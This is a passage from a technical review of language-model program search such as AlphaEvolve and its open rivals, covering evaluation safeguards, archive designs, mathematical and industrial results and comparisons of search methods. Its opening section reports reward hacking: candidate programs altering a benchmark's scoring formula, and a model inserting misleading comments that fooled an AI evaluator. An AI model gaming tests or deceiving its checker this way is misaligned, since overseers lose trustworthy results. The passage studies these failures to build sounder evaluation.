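The most direct fix is to prevent the candidate from changing the scoring. *Progress over Points* (2025) presents a benchmark in which programs compete to train a language model quickly. At run time, the benchmark sets the training data, the validation data and the length of the validation texts, whatever the candidate's code specifies. It also substitutes its own formula for measuring errors, because some programs had improved their score by changing the formula. This prevents tampering with anything the designers thought to protect, but it doesn't correct faults in the protected parts, such as the straight lines in the network problem.

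Repeating an evaluation reduces only the effect of luck, so a program that exploits a loophole still gets a high score every time. The repetitions must also vary whatever could affect the result. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using language models for economic theory, reports that some of its numerical checks used only one set of random numbers.

Held-out tests, which the search never uses, can catch both lucky winners and many exploits. Stroebl and colleagues could see the false acceptances only because they had a second set of tests. Under the tests used for selection, every accepted program would have counted as right. But held-out tests written by the same people are likely to have the same gaps, such as random inputs that all have one shape. Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. If a team compares 50 finalists on them and picks the best, luck again affects the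 result. If it changes the search each time the held-out result disappoints, it has begun to optimise against those tests too.

A second test can help a lot if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is right and each test accepts 1% of wrong candidates. If the errors are unrelated, only 0.01% of wrong candidates pass both tests. The second test then raises the share of right candidates among those accepted from 1% to 50%, and a third such test raises it to 99%. But errors are seldom unrelated, because a wrong candidate that passes one test is often plausible. If 30% of the wrong candidates that pass the first test also pass the second, the share rises only to about 3%.

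Iyengar measured how strongly the errors of eight language-model judges overlap. On a set of maths problems, the judges accepted wrong answers about half the time on average. A third of the wrong answers passed six or more of the eight judges, compared with about 15% if the judges' errors were unrelated. Taking the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised the acceptance of wrong answers on these problems from 50.7% to 53.4%. On the science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates per question, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. Whether more judges help depends on the task, so it is worth measuring on a sample of that task.

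Using a model to check accepted programs for cheating has similar limits. *Effective Harness Engineering* describes a system in which a separate agent inspects the code of every candidate that passes, and suspected exploits are not used as examples. This can stop an exploit from spreading, but the inspector can also be fooled. *AI Finds A Way* reports a case in which a model added misleading comments to the programs it wrote, and the AI evaluator judged the comments instead of the code. Lange and colleagues tuned language models to detect three kinds of error in kernels. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time on balanced samples, where guessing would give 50%. The team used them to decide which kernels to run first, and they are accurate enough for that but far too inaccurate for a final verdict.

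More checking by models brings diminishing returns. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), a model looks for specific errors in a solution, and 16 votes decide whether each proposed error is real. Examining solutions in finer detail caught more wrong ones at first, but the improvement then levelled off. *Theorist Toolbox* gives a reason to expect this. If the model that proposes a claim and the model that tries to refute it both treat the same false lemma as true, the claim will survive every attempt to refute it.

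Exact rechecks, where possible, avoid the problem of shared errors. They are often too slow or awkward to run on every candidate, so it is common to search with an approximate test and recheck only the winner. Georgiev and colleagues did something like this for a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits through a corridor with two turns. Standard software for intersecting shapes accumulated errors over thousands of steps, so they divided space into small cells, moved the object in tiny steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor the whole way. They estimate the object's volume at 1.84, but the guaranteed minimum is 1.81, which is still more than the roughly 1.77 they calculated for the better of the two earlier designs.

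## How AlphaEvolve and its relatives search

To start AlphaEvolve, a user supplies a complete program, marks the parts that the model may rewrite, and adds a test that returns one or more scores. The starting program can be crude, with functions that do nothing but return a constant. The system then runs the same cycle thousands of times:

```
parent, others = archive.sample()       # 1  choose programs
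prompt = build_prompt(parent, others)   # 2  show them to the model
edit   = model(prompt)                  # 3  get a change
child  = apply(edit, parent)            # 4  make the change
scores = test(child)                    # 5  run the test
archive.add(child, scores)              # 6  store the result
```

Google DeepMind illustrates the cycle with a program that trains a network to classify images. In line 1, the archive supplies a parent program to change and other programs as inspiration. The parent builds a network from three standard blocks that classifies 86.2% of images correctly. An earlier program without such blocks reaches 79.6%. Line 2 puts both programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for a new idea.

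In line 3 the model replies with edits instead of a new program. Each edit contains an exact copy of a piece of the parent's code and the text to replace it. One edit in the example raises the number of blocks from three to six, and another switches to a training method that keeps the network's weights small. Line 4 makes the replacements, line 5 trains the new network and measures its accuracy, and line 6 stores the program for later use. The edits leave the rest of the code unchanged, so the model can't damage a long program by miscopying it. For very short programs, AlphaEvolve can have the model rewrite the whole program instead.

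The prompt can change from cycle to cycle. Users can add equations or whole papers, and they can supply alternative wordings for AlphaEvolve to pick from at random. A model can also write extra instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate archive. In the 2025 experiments, two Gemini models proposed the edits. The fast one made most of the proposals, and the more capable one occasionally made better ones.

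Many cycles run at once without waiting for each other. Georgiev and colleagues tried between 2 and 20 parallel processes on the inequality that cost only a few dollars to improve. With 20 processes, the search beat the published value much sooner but needed more model calls in total, probably because a cycle can't build on an improvement that another cycle hasn't finished testing.

### Islands and MAP-Elites

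Line 1 determines what the search builds on. The archive has to keep some weaker programs too, or the search can get stuck on the top scorer. Google DeepMind says only that AlphaEvolve's archive is inspired by a combination of two older methods, islands and MAP-Elites.

An island model splits the archive into separate populations, called islands. All the programs in one prompt come from the same island, and the result goes back there, so a successful program can't crowd out programs on other islands that need more time to improve. To limit the time spent on dead ends, FunSearch regularly emptied the half of its islands whose best programs scored lowest, and restarted each with the best program from a surviving island.

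MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid according to features other than the score, and keeps only the best program in each cell. An invented archive for the problem of packing 26 circles might sort programs by length and running time:

| Running time | Under 50 lines | 50 to 200 lines | Over 200 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 2.50 | 2.58 | 2.60 |
| 10 seconds or more | 2.56 | 2.61 | 2.63 |

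A new program that is short and fast and scores 2.54 enters the grid because it beats the 2.50 in its cell, even though the other five programs are better. A long, slow program that scores 2.62 is rejected because it doesn't beat the program in its own cell, even though it beats every program outside it. The method gives up some good candidates to keep different ones, which helps only if the features are related to how the programs work. A grid sorted by the number of comments in the code, for example, would preserve differences that don't matter.

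### What changed after FunSearch

FunSearch evolved a much smaller piece of code. For cap sets, a fixed program went through all 6,561 possible lists in order of priority and added each one that didn't break the rule. The model wrote only the function that assigned the priorities. Google DeepMind compares the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines |
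| Language | Python | Any |
| Time per test | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors |
| Samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small, with no gain from larger ones | The best available, with gains from better ones |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also scores, instructions and background |
| Goals | One score | Several scores |

The rows depend on each other. For instance, only a fairly strong model can sensibly edit hundreds of lines. The comparison doesn't show which change mattered most, because the models improved at the same time as everything else. Other groups have since built open versions of the idea, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

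### Why the candidates are programs

Most of the mathematical problems ask for an object, such as an arrangement of points. Both systems evolve programs that produce the object, although a model could write down its coordinates directly. Georgiev and colleagues explain why using the problem of connecting 50 points with as many links as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four links.

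A traditional search starts with a random network and adds or removes one link at a time. There are 1,225 possible links and so 2^1,225 networks, and the search easily gets stuck in a messy one that no single change improves. The best network has 175 links and a very regular structure. A known recipe for it fits into a few lines of Python:

```
links = []
for a in range(5):
    for b in range(5):
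        links.append((("P", a, b), ("P", a, (b + 1) % 5)))
        links.append((("Q", a, b), ("Q", a, (b + 2) % 5)))
        for c in range(5):
            links.append((("P", a, b), ("Q", c, (a*c + b) % 5)))
```

Changing the last line can move 125 links at once and still give a regular network. Most messy networks can't be built by a short program, so a search among short programs rarely encounters them. But many programs build the best network, and the search has to find only one. A model call takes far more computation than adding a link, but the search may need thousands or millions of times fewer candidates.

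This argument fails for objects without a regular structure. The best arrangement of 26 circles in a square may have no description much shorter than its list of coordinates. Google DeepMind suspects that programs that build the object directly work better when the solution is highly symmetric, and programs that search for it work better otherwise.

### Search mode

If the test is fast, an ordinary search program can check millions of objects while a language model writes one. AlphaEvolve's search mode exploits this by having the model write the search programs. Each program is given the best object found so far and a fixed time to run, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it produces.

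Georgiev and colleagues arrived at this idea after an earlier approach failed. In their first experiment, the model proposed mathematical functions directly, and its slowness slowed the whole process. They then had the test try thousands of simple variations of each function, but the fixed list of variations restricted the search. In search mode, the model can write its own variations.

Programs that make big changes gain the most early in a run, while the successful ones near a record make fine adjustments. The final object often comes from a chain of programs, none of which needs to find it from scratch. One drawback is that a program's score depends on when it ran, since later programs start from better objects. The programs are also hard to interpret, although anyone can still study the object itself.

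One of AlphaEvolve's successes was on the problem of marking as many points as possible on a 64 × 64 grid so that no three form an isosceles triangle. Three evenly spaced points on a line also count as one. Other researchers had found 110 points and suspected that 112 were possible, because the 32 × 32 grid allows 56 and doubling the side of the grid often doubles the best number. Many months of attempts had not produced a set of 112, but AlphaEvolve found one after a few days when given hints about its probable symmetry.

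### Generalizer mode

An arrangement for a 64 × 64 grid solves the problem only for that size. In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve evolves one program that has to work for every size, and scores it by its average result over many sizes. This is meant to help the model find a pattern in the best solutions for small sizes and write it as a general rule.

The main example concerns Kakeya and Nikodym sets. Arithmetic in this problem works like a clock with p hours, where p is prime, so p − 1 is followed by 0. In three dimensions there are p³ points. A line starts at one point and repeats the same step until it comes back, so it has p points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction. For every point in the space, a Nikodym set contains all the other points of some line through that point. The aim in both cases is to use as few points as possible.

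For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a three-dimensional Kakeya set with

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. That makes 53 of the 125 points for p = 5, and 266,501 of about a million for p = 101. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms and a less precise remainder that grows no faster than p, so the gain is small. AlphaEvolve's test could only count points for particular primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived the general formula and a proof, and the team checked the formula against the counts. In four and five dimensions, where AlphaEvolve again improved only the smaller terms, the mathematicians had to check the proofs by hand.

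Nikodym sets required more human work. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces that were hard for Deep Think to analyse. The mathematicians started from this construction, replaced the surfaces with simpler ones, added randomness, and obtained smaller sets than anyone had before.

A program can still fail on problem sizes that it wasn't scored on. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid except for one free square in each row and column. The team scored programs only on values of n that are perfect squares, such as 2025 (45²). AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all perfect squares. For n = 2025, that solution uses 2,112 tiles, while an easy construction uses 4,048. The same program did well on some non-square values of n and badly on others.

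Results can be misleading even at very large test sizes. In another problem, the goal is to choose about √p numbers whose sums and products, modulo p, take few different values. For p around a billion, AlphaEvolve's sets slightly beat the known rate of growth. The team's analysis showed that this advantage came from the limited size of p and would not last as p grew. They also found that programs generalised better when the prompt included only solutions for small sizes.

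### Multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, four for each of the 16 entries in the product. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, though with more additions. A 4 × 4 matrix consists of four 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again for each multiplication of two blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

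The same nesting works for matrices of any size. Multiplying two large blocks takes far more work than adding them, so the number of multiplications determines how fast the total work grows. With 49 multiplications per 4 × 4 step, the work for n × n matrices grows as n^2.8074; with 48, it grows as n^2.7925. For matrices with 4,096 rows, using 48 instead of 49 would reduce the number of multiplications by about 12% if the nesting continues down to single numbers.

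Schemes with fewer than 49 multiplications already existed, but nobody could nest them. One uses a trick that Shmuel Winograd published in 1968, which computes x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ as

(x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

This has three multiplications instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so each can be computed once and used in four entries of the result. For 4 × 4 matrices the total is 32 + 8 + 8 = 48. But the formula requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices, so it fails when the entries are blocks. AlphaTensor, an earlier AI system for such problems, had found a scheme with 47 multiplications that can be nested, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

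A nestable scheme with 48 multiplications has 2,304 coefficients, which must satisfy 4,096 equations. AlphaEvolve evolved a program to search for these coefficients. The starting program was a standard optimiser, which begins with random coefficients and repeatedly shifts each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The score combined the smallest number of multiplications the program reached with the share of random starts that reached it. Including that share rewarded partial progress, because a change that made success more frequent raised the score even when the smallest number stayed the same.

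The winning program was the result of 15 mutations. It starts from smaller coefficients, adds random noise that fades over time, and sometimes replaces coefficients at random. It also penalises large coefficients, as well as any that are not whole or half numbers, with the second penalty growing over time. Google DeepMind calls the changes highly non-trivial. Most of the tricks are familiar in machine learning, so the hard part was probably finding a combination and settings that work together. The same approach reduced the number of multiplications needed for 14 combinations of matrix sizes in all, for example from 93 to 90 for a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 6 matrix.

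Google DeepMind describes AlphaEvolve as the first method to find a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, but whether it was first is uncertain. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) credit AlphaEvolve with the discovery but say in a footnote that an earlier paper had announced a similar result.

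Multiplying two complex numbers takes three or four ordinary multiplications, so the scheme saved nothing for 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers. Dumas and colleagues removed this limitation by transforming the scheme so that its coefficients are all fractions. They inserted a matrix and its inverse between factors, which changes the coefficients but not the product or the number of multiplications. The scheme now works in any arithmetic where one can divide by 2.

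Their version still needed 315 additions and similar operations per step. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced this to 204. Converting the matrices beforehand into a form that needs fewer additions saves more, bringing the total work to about 7n^2.7925 for the 2025 version, 5.67n^2.7925 for the best 2026 version and 5n^2.8074 for Strassen's scheme.

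By these formulas, a matrix needed nearly 7 billion rows in 2025 for 48 multiplications to beat 49, and needs about 4,500 now. The estimate leaves out the conversions, other smaller terms and the time a computer spends moving data, so the real threshold could be quite different. Rounding errors also matter in practice, and *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) addresses them. AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications, but human mathematicians did most of the work of making that reduction useful.

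### Successes and failures

In the first AlphaEvolve paper, Google DeepMind reports results on more than 50 mathematical problems, which give a better idea of how often the method works than one famous result does. The system matched the best known construction on about 75% of the problems, improved it on about 20%, and did worse on the remaining 5% or so. For 50 problems, that would be 10 improvements and two or three failures. Many of the matched constructions are probably already the best possible.

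The 20% success rate is not a good estimate for open problems in general, because the researchers selected the problems and all of them ask for a better object of some kind. Two outside mathematicians, Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, suggested and helped set up the problems that led to most of the discoveries. At least one of the improvements also did not set a record. The paper reports that the upper bound on a constant in Fourier analysis fell from 0.3523 to 0.3521, but Georgiev and colleagues cite an earlier and better bound of 0.32831.

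Georgiev and colleagues, who include both mathematicians, later described 67 problems, some of them already solved. They give no overall count, but report that AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. They also list the failures. In one, AlphaEvolve had to write a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which, for any d, the sum of every d-th term up to any point stays between −2 and 2. The longest such sequence has 1,160 terms, but AlphaEvolve reached only 200 unaided and 380 with a hint about the structure. This may be a poor problem for step-by-step improvement, because a good short sequence need not be the start of a long one.

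For a classical inequality whose best constant is known to be 1.5675, AlphaEvolve reached 1.508, and about 1.533 with hints. It also searched for counterexamples to several conjectures, including Sidorenko's about networks and Crouzeix's about matrices. It found none, which may be because the conjectures are true.

In another experiment, the task was to split the product 1 × 2 × … × N into N whole-number factors, with the smallest factor as large as possible. AlphaEvolve improved on an existing program for 20 values of N. An exact method later showed that AlphaEvolve had reached the optimum for 10 of the 20 and fallen short by 1 to 3 for the rest.

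AlphaEvolve also helped the mathematicians find a mistake they had made. They believed they knew exactly when a certain inequality about polynomials holds, and tried to confirm this by using AlphaEvolve to search for counterexamples to every stronger version. The search failed to rule out some of these versions. The team then noticed they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, and proposed two sharper inequalities, which another mathematician has since proved.

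Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve works best when small changes to a candidate change the score smoothly. They consider it good at finding the right combination of standard ideas, but probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

### Records that other methods have beaten

Several of AlphaEvolve's records didn't last long. In the table, a larger number is better:

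| Problem | Before | AlphaEvolve | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number sets with few sums but many differences | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.173077, by mathematical construction |
| How flat-topped a function combined with itself can be | 0.88922 | 0.8962 | 0.901564, by gradient methods, then 0.961, by AlphaEvolve |
| 26 circles in a square | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | Improved in later decimals by refining the published packing, then again by AlphaEvolve |

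The new record for sums and differences came from methods similar to those that had produced the value AlphaEvolve beat. For the flat-topped functions, two researchers used gradients, which show how to change every part of a function at once to improve the score. Georgiev and colleagues saw this and ran AlphaEvolve again. After a few hours it was using gradients too, and it eventually reached 0.961 with a function of 50,000 steps. The circle record was easy to improve because the published packing gave truncated values, and further gains depend mostly on computing time.

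Other researchers have also improved AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 14 points in space, which keeps the ratio of the largest to the smallest distance between points low. Johann Schellhorn refined its packings of hexagons and noticed that AlphaEvolve had not made the final construction completely symmetric, though a person would probably have tried that. But Damek Davis could not improve AlphaEvolve's value for the inequality that had cost a few dollars, even after trying a range of optimisation methods.

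The losses don't make the search useless, since they show that it can quickly supply a good value for others to work on.

### Use in Google's own systems

For industrial uses, the question is whether a program saves time or money, and running it can answer that directly. One of the first was in Google's data centres, where a scheduler assigns jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't take another job even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a simple formula for ranking the available machines:

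score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes. A machine with 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free scores −2.5, because the job takes a quarter of each. A machine with 8 processors and 10 gigabytes free scores −4.6, because the job would leave six processors with only 2 gigabytes between them. The scheduler picks the machine with the higher score, which avoids leaving those six processors idle for lack of memory.

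Google DeepMind tested the formula in a simulator on data the search had not used, then deployed it across all of Google's data centres. Measurements there confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. This is unusually good evidence for an evolved program because it comes from the real system as well as the simulator.

AlphaEvolve also sped up an important piece of the software for training Gemini by 23% on average, which shortened the whole training by 1%. These figures are consistent if that piece took about 5% of the training time. It sped up another piece, which runs a finished model on graphics chips, by 32%, and experts confirmed that the new code was correct for all possible inputs. Its change to a chip design was less impressive because it removed unnecessary bits that other design software also caught.

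Google DeepMind said in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. It also reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in fast memory, a task that had taken people months. In Google's database Spanner, AlphaEvolve reduced the extra data written to storage for each request by 20%. Outside computing, it cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30% and raised the share of power-grid problems for which a model finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.

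Google also sells access to AlphaEvolve. Using it, the payment company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its molecular simulations about four times as fast. FM Logistic used it to improve its routes by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, the old routes totalled about 150,000 kilometres a year, so this was a small operation.

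The update lists successes chosen by the company that sells the product. It doesn't mention how many attempts failed, and it gives few details about how hard anyone had tried to optimise the earlier versions. A doubling in speed may therefore reflect an excellent search or a program that nobody had tuned before.

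## How much the search procedure contributes

A record from a system like AlphaEvolve depends on the language model, the search procedure, the formulation of the problem, the hints people supplied and the computing budget. Most announced records involve changes to several of these at once, so readers can't tell which change was responsible. In some 2026 experiments that varied one factor at a time, elaborate search procedures often did little better than simple ones.

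### Nine problems at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues, who also ran the noisy agent-design experiment, compared search procedures on nine mathematical problems from the first AlphaEvolve paper. AlphaEvolve isn't public, so they used the open system ShinkaEvolve instead.

They compared it with two simple methods. Independent sampling asks the model for up to 2,000 programs and keeps the best. The sequential method asks for 20 programs at a time, for ten rounds, before it starts over. From the second round on, each prompt includes three programs picked at random from those that ran without errors in the previous round. Because this choice ignores scores, the method lacks the selection that is supposed to drive an evolutionary search. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem and used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompt, which contained little expert knowledge.

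| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest peak of a function combined with itself | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Flattest top of such a combination | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős overlap problem | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
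| Sums and differences of number sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of distances among 16 points | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Balls touching a central one in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| 26 circles in a square | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

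On the nine problems, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling five times, tied twice and lost twice. Against the sequential method, it won three times, tied twice and lost four times. Showing the model some earlier programs therefore seems to help a little, while ShinkaEvolve's other components made no clear difference.

Results were similar on other tasks. Both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation puzzles. In ten machine learning competitions, the sequential method beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, and independent sampling beat it in two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so both simple methods needed an extra step in which the model read the error messages and fixed its code.

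The evidence is limited because the researchers could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, and a second run might reverse a close result such as 0.3810 against 0.3811. They also tested only one elaborate system thoroughly. OpenEvolve crashed on three of the nine problems and did worse than the others on the remaining six, but it used different models and only 300 rounds. On the other hand, the researchers adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour because the defaults were not competitive.

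The most important exception is the problem of balls in eleven dimensions. The simple methods reached 438, far behind both AlphaEvolve's 593 and the earlier record of 592. Models usually write down an arrangement directly, at least at first, rather than extending a known one. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge, so its lead could come from either of these or from its search. The methods performed similarly at $20, but that may not hold on a problem this hard.

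### Hints, formulations and starting programs

Gideoni and colleagues also ran ShinkaEvolve three times on the 26 circles with its usual prompt, which contains expert hints, and three times without the hints. One hint is to put larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. All three runs with the hints found the best packing, but only one run without them did. With so few runs, the difference could be due to chance. If the hints made no difference and four of the six runs were going to succeed anyway, all three hinted runs would be among those four one time in five.

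The same hints made the simple methods worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and the sequential method from 2.6359 to 2.621. The researchers suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct that system's typical mistakes. Independent sampling did benefit from a prompt that included a function for computing the largest possible radii for given centres, and it then found ShinkaEvolve's best packing within 1,000 samples. When two systems use different prompts, the difference in their results may therefore come from the prompts.

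Changing the formulation had a larger effect than changing the search. The uncertainty inequality limits how soon a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve built the functions from four fixed polynomials, and every method got stuck at 0.3521 with that formulation. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to keep the numbers manageable. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. That improvement is roughly 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's, but the result is still worse than the older bound of 0.32831.

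The effect also works in reverse. When the researchers limited circles to a radius of 0.1, all three methods found the same packing value, 2.514. They conclude that the search space limits how good a result can be and that most procedures can reach that limit. This conclusion fits the problems where the methods agree, but not the eleven-dimensional problem, where none of them came close to the limit.

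Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, put much of their effort into formulating the problem. The task is to fill a grid with zeros and as many ones as possible, so that no three rows and three columns have ones at all nine places where they cross. Mathematicians usually state it in terms of networks, but language models handle networks badly, so the researchers used grids.

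They also designed a score that rewards near misses. Each program produces two grids. The first must obey the rule and earns a point for every 1 it contains. Those points are doubled if the grid ties the best so far and quadrupled if it beats the best. The second grid may break the rule, and earns up to half a point for containing fewer forbidden patterns than a random grid with the same number of 1s would.

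OpenEvolve found grids that match the known upper limit on the number of ones for three grid sizes, at $15 to $30 per size. This settles the maximum for those sizes, which is 116 for an 11 × 21 grid, for example. The researchers also give lower bounds for 41 other sizes, but knew of no earlier published values to compare them with. The search found the maximum for only four of seven sizes where it was already known, so some of the 41 bounds are probably too low. The researchers didn't test other formulations or search methods, so it is unknown how much the formulation or the search method contributed to the results.

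The starting program is another human choice that can account for most of the result. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports ten new records at a total cost of $27.72. A script of about 400 lines repeatedly prompted Claude Fable 5.1 to write a complete new packing program, ran it on 12 different circle counts and kept it if the total improved. The records, for ten circle counts between 101 and 114, are 2.4% to 5.4% above the old ones, and Packomania, the database that tracks such packings, accepted them.

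However, Sander's results show that the simple starting program beat all ten old records before the first paid call to the model. The search then raised the total for all 12 targets by 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. At least three quarters of the gain over the old records therefore came from the starting program.

The old records were also weak. The record for 101 circles was 5.164, but those for 102, 103, 105 and 106 were lower. Adding tiny circles in the gaps of the 101-circle packing would have beaten all four.

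Georgiev and colleagues observed that people who knew a problem's subject got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did. This wasn't a controlled comparison. Experts may give better hints, but they may also choose more suitable problems, write stricter tests or notice sooner that a run has gone wrong.

### Larger budgets and updated weights

Twenty dollars is a small budget compared with the roughly $500 per problem that Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) spent running TTT-Discover in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*. The system keeps an archive, as AlphaEvolve does, but also trains the model during the search. Each trained model has to solve only one problem, so it doesn't matter if it gets worse at everything else.

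At each of the 50 steps, the system picks eight earlier solutions from the archive, favouring those that have led to high scores and those it has seldom used. The model makes 64 attempts to improve each one, and the test scores all 512 attempts. Training then adjusts a small set of added weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the next step uses the adjusted model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score, but a search for a record-breaking result needs only one exceptional attempt. Suppose three attempts score 0, 10 and 12. Ordinary training compares them with their average of 7.3, so it makes both the second and the third more likely. TTT-Discover first replaces each score R with e^(βR). At β = 1, the third attempt counts 7.4 times as much as the second, and only the third is above the new average, so training makes only that one more likely. The system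 adjusts β during the run because too high a value early on makes training unstable, and too low a value later means small improvements have almost no effect on training.

The researchers also gave independent sampling and OpenEvolve the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, and the same 25,600 attempts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) added two versions in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* Both leave the weights fixed. One keeps TTT-Discover's archive, and the other lets the model write notes for itself.

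The table shows the results on three of the problems from the $20 comparison. The Erdős overlap problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal groups so that the most common difference between a number in one group and a number in the other occurs as few times as possible.

| Method | Erdős overlap (lower is better) | Lowest peak (lower is better) | Flattest top (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
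| Independent sampling | 0.380906 | 1.51004 | 0.9344 |
| OpenEvolve | 0.380965 | 1.50719 | 0.9449 |
| Archive, fixed weights | 0.380945 | 1.50597 | 0.9537 |
| Archive, updated weights | 0.380876 | 1.50287 | 0.9591 |
| Archive, fixed weights and notes | 0.380862 | 1.50275 | 0.9608 |

An archive clearly helped on the second and third problems. On the first, independent sampling beat OpenEvolve, the plain archive, and AlphaEvolve's published result of 0.380924. OpenEvolve may be better than these results suggest, because its prompts grew so long that many answers hit the length limit before they were complete.

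Updating the weights gave better results than the archive alone on all three problems. The gap between TTT-Discover and independent sampling was much larger on a practical task, writing a graphics-chip program that performs one step of protein structure prediction. TTT-Discover's program took 2,198 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 chip, compared with 4,531 for the best human entry in a competition and 9,220 for the best of 25,600 independent samples. The archive and the training together made the program about four times as fast as the best independent sample, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects. In a second competition, TTT-Discover again beat independent sampling but not the best human entry.

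The notes worked at least as well as the training. Every few steps, the model in Liu and colleagues' system reads the latest results and updates two lists of notes. One list contains practical advice, such as errors to avoid, and the other contains ideas behind changes that raised a score. In the next steps, the model picks ideas that might suit a given program and turns them into specific instructions for half of the new attempts, while the other half get only the practical advice.

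Across five problems and three models, this method beat the published results of the trained versions in all nine comparisons. On the three problems where the researchers measured computation, it used 83% to 85% less. The archive already gives the model earlier programs, and the notes explain why some of them were better.

The differences are small, however, and chance may explain some of them. Liu and colleagues took the scores of the trained versions from the original papers instead of rerunning them. When they combined notes and training on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.9441 on the flattest top, slightly worse than the 0.9448 it reached with neither. The two methods may interfere with each other, or scores may vary by this much from run to run.

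Training can also go on for too long. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a similar method for writing fast code performed best after one or two training steps and then got worse. The experiment used only 320 attempts and lacked some of TTT-Discover's safeguards. The researchers suggest that detailed scores let the model learn all it can within a few steps, and then it concentrates on too few kinds of answer.

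Bhan and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed in their work on filling grids with ones, despite the word "reinforced" in its title. They contrast their approach with TTT-Discover.

### Ways to organise a search

*Evaluation-driven Scaling for Scientific Discovery* (Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for organised search. Its system, SimpleTES, runs attempts in parallel, refines them using the test's feedback, and selects locally which to continue. Using the open gpt-oss models, it consistently outperformed both stronger models and more elaborate systems on 21 problems from six fields. It more than doubled the speed of a common program for LASSO, a statistical method that picks out the few variables that matter. It also cut the extra operations needed to run programs on a quantum computer by 24.5%.

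These results suggest that a well-organised search can make up for a weaker model. SimpleTES is a fairly simple design, so the results contradict Gideoni and colleagues less than it may seem.

Ye and colleagues also trained models on the records of successful searches. The trained models then solved new problems that the original models had failed on, whereas TTT-Discover trains a model for a single problem.

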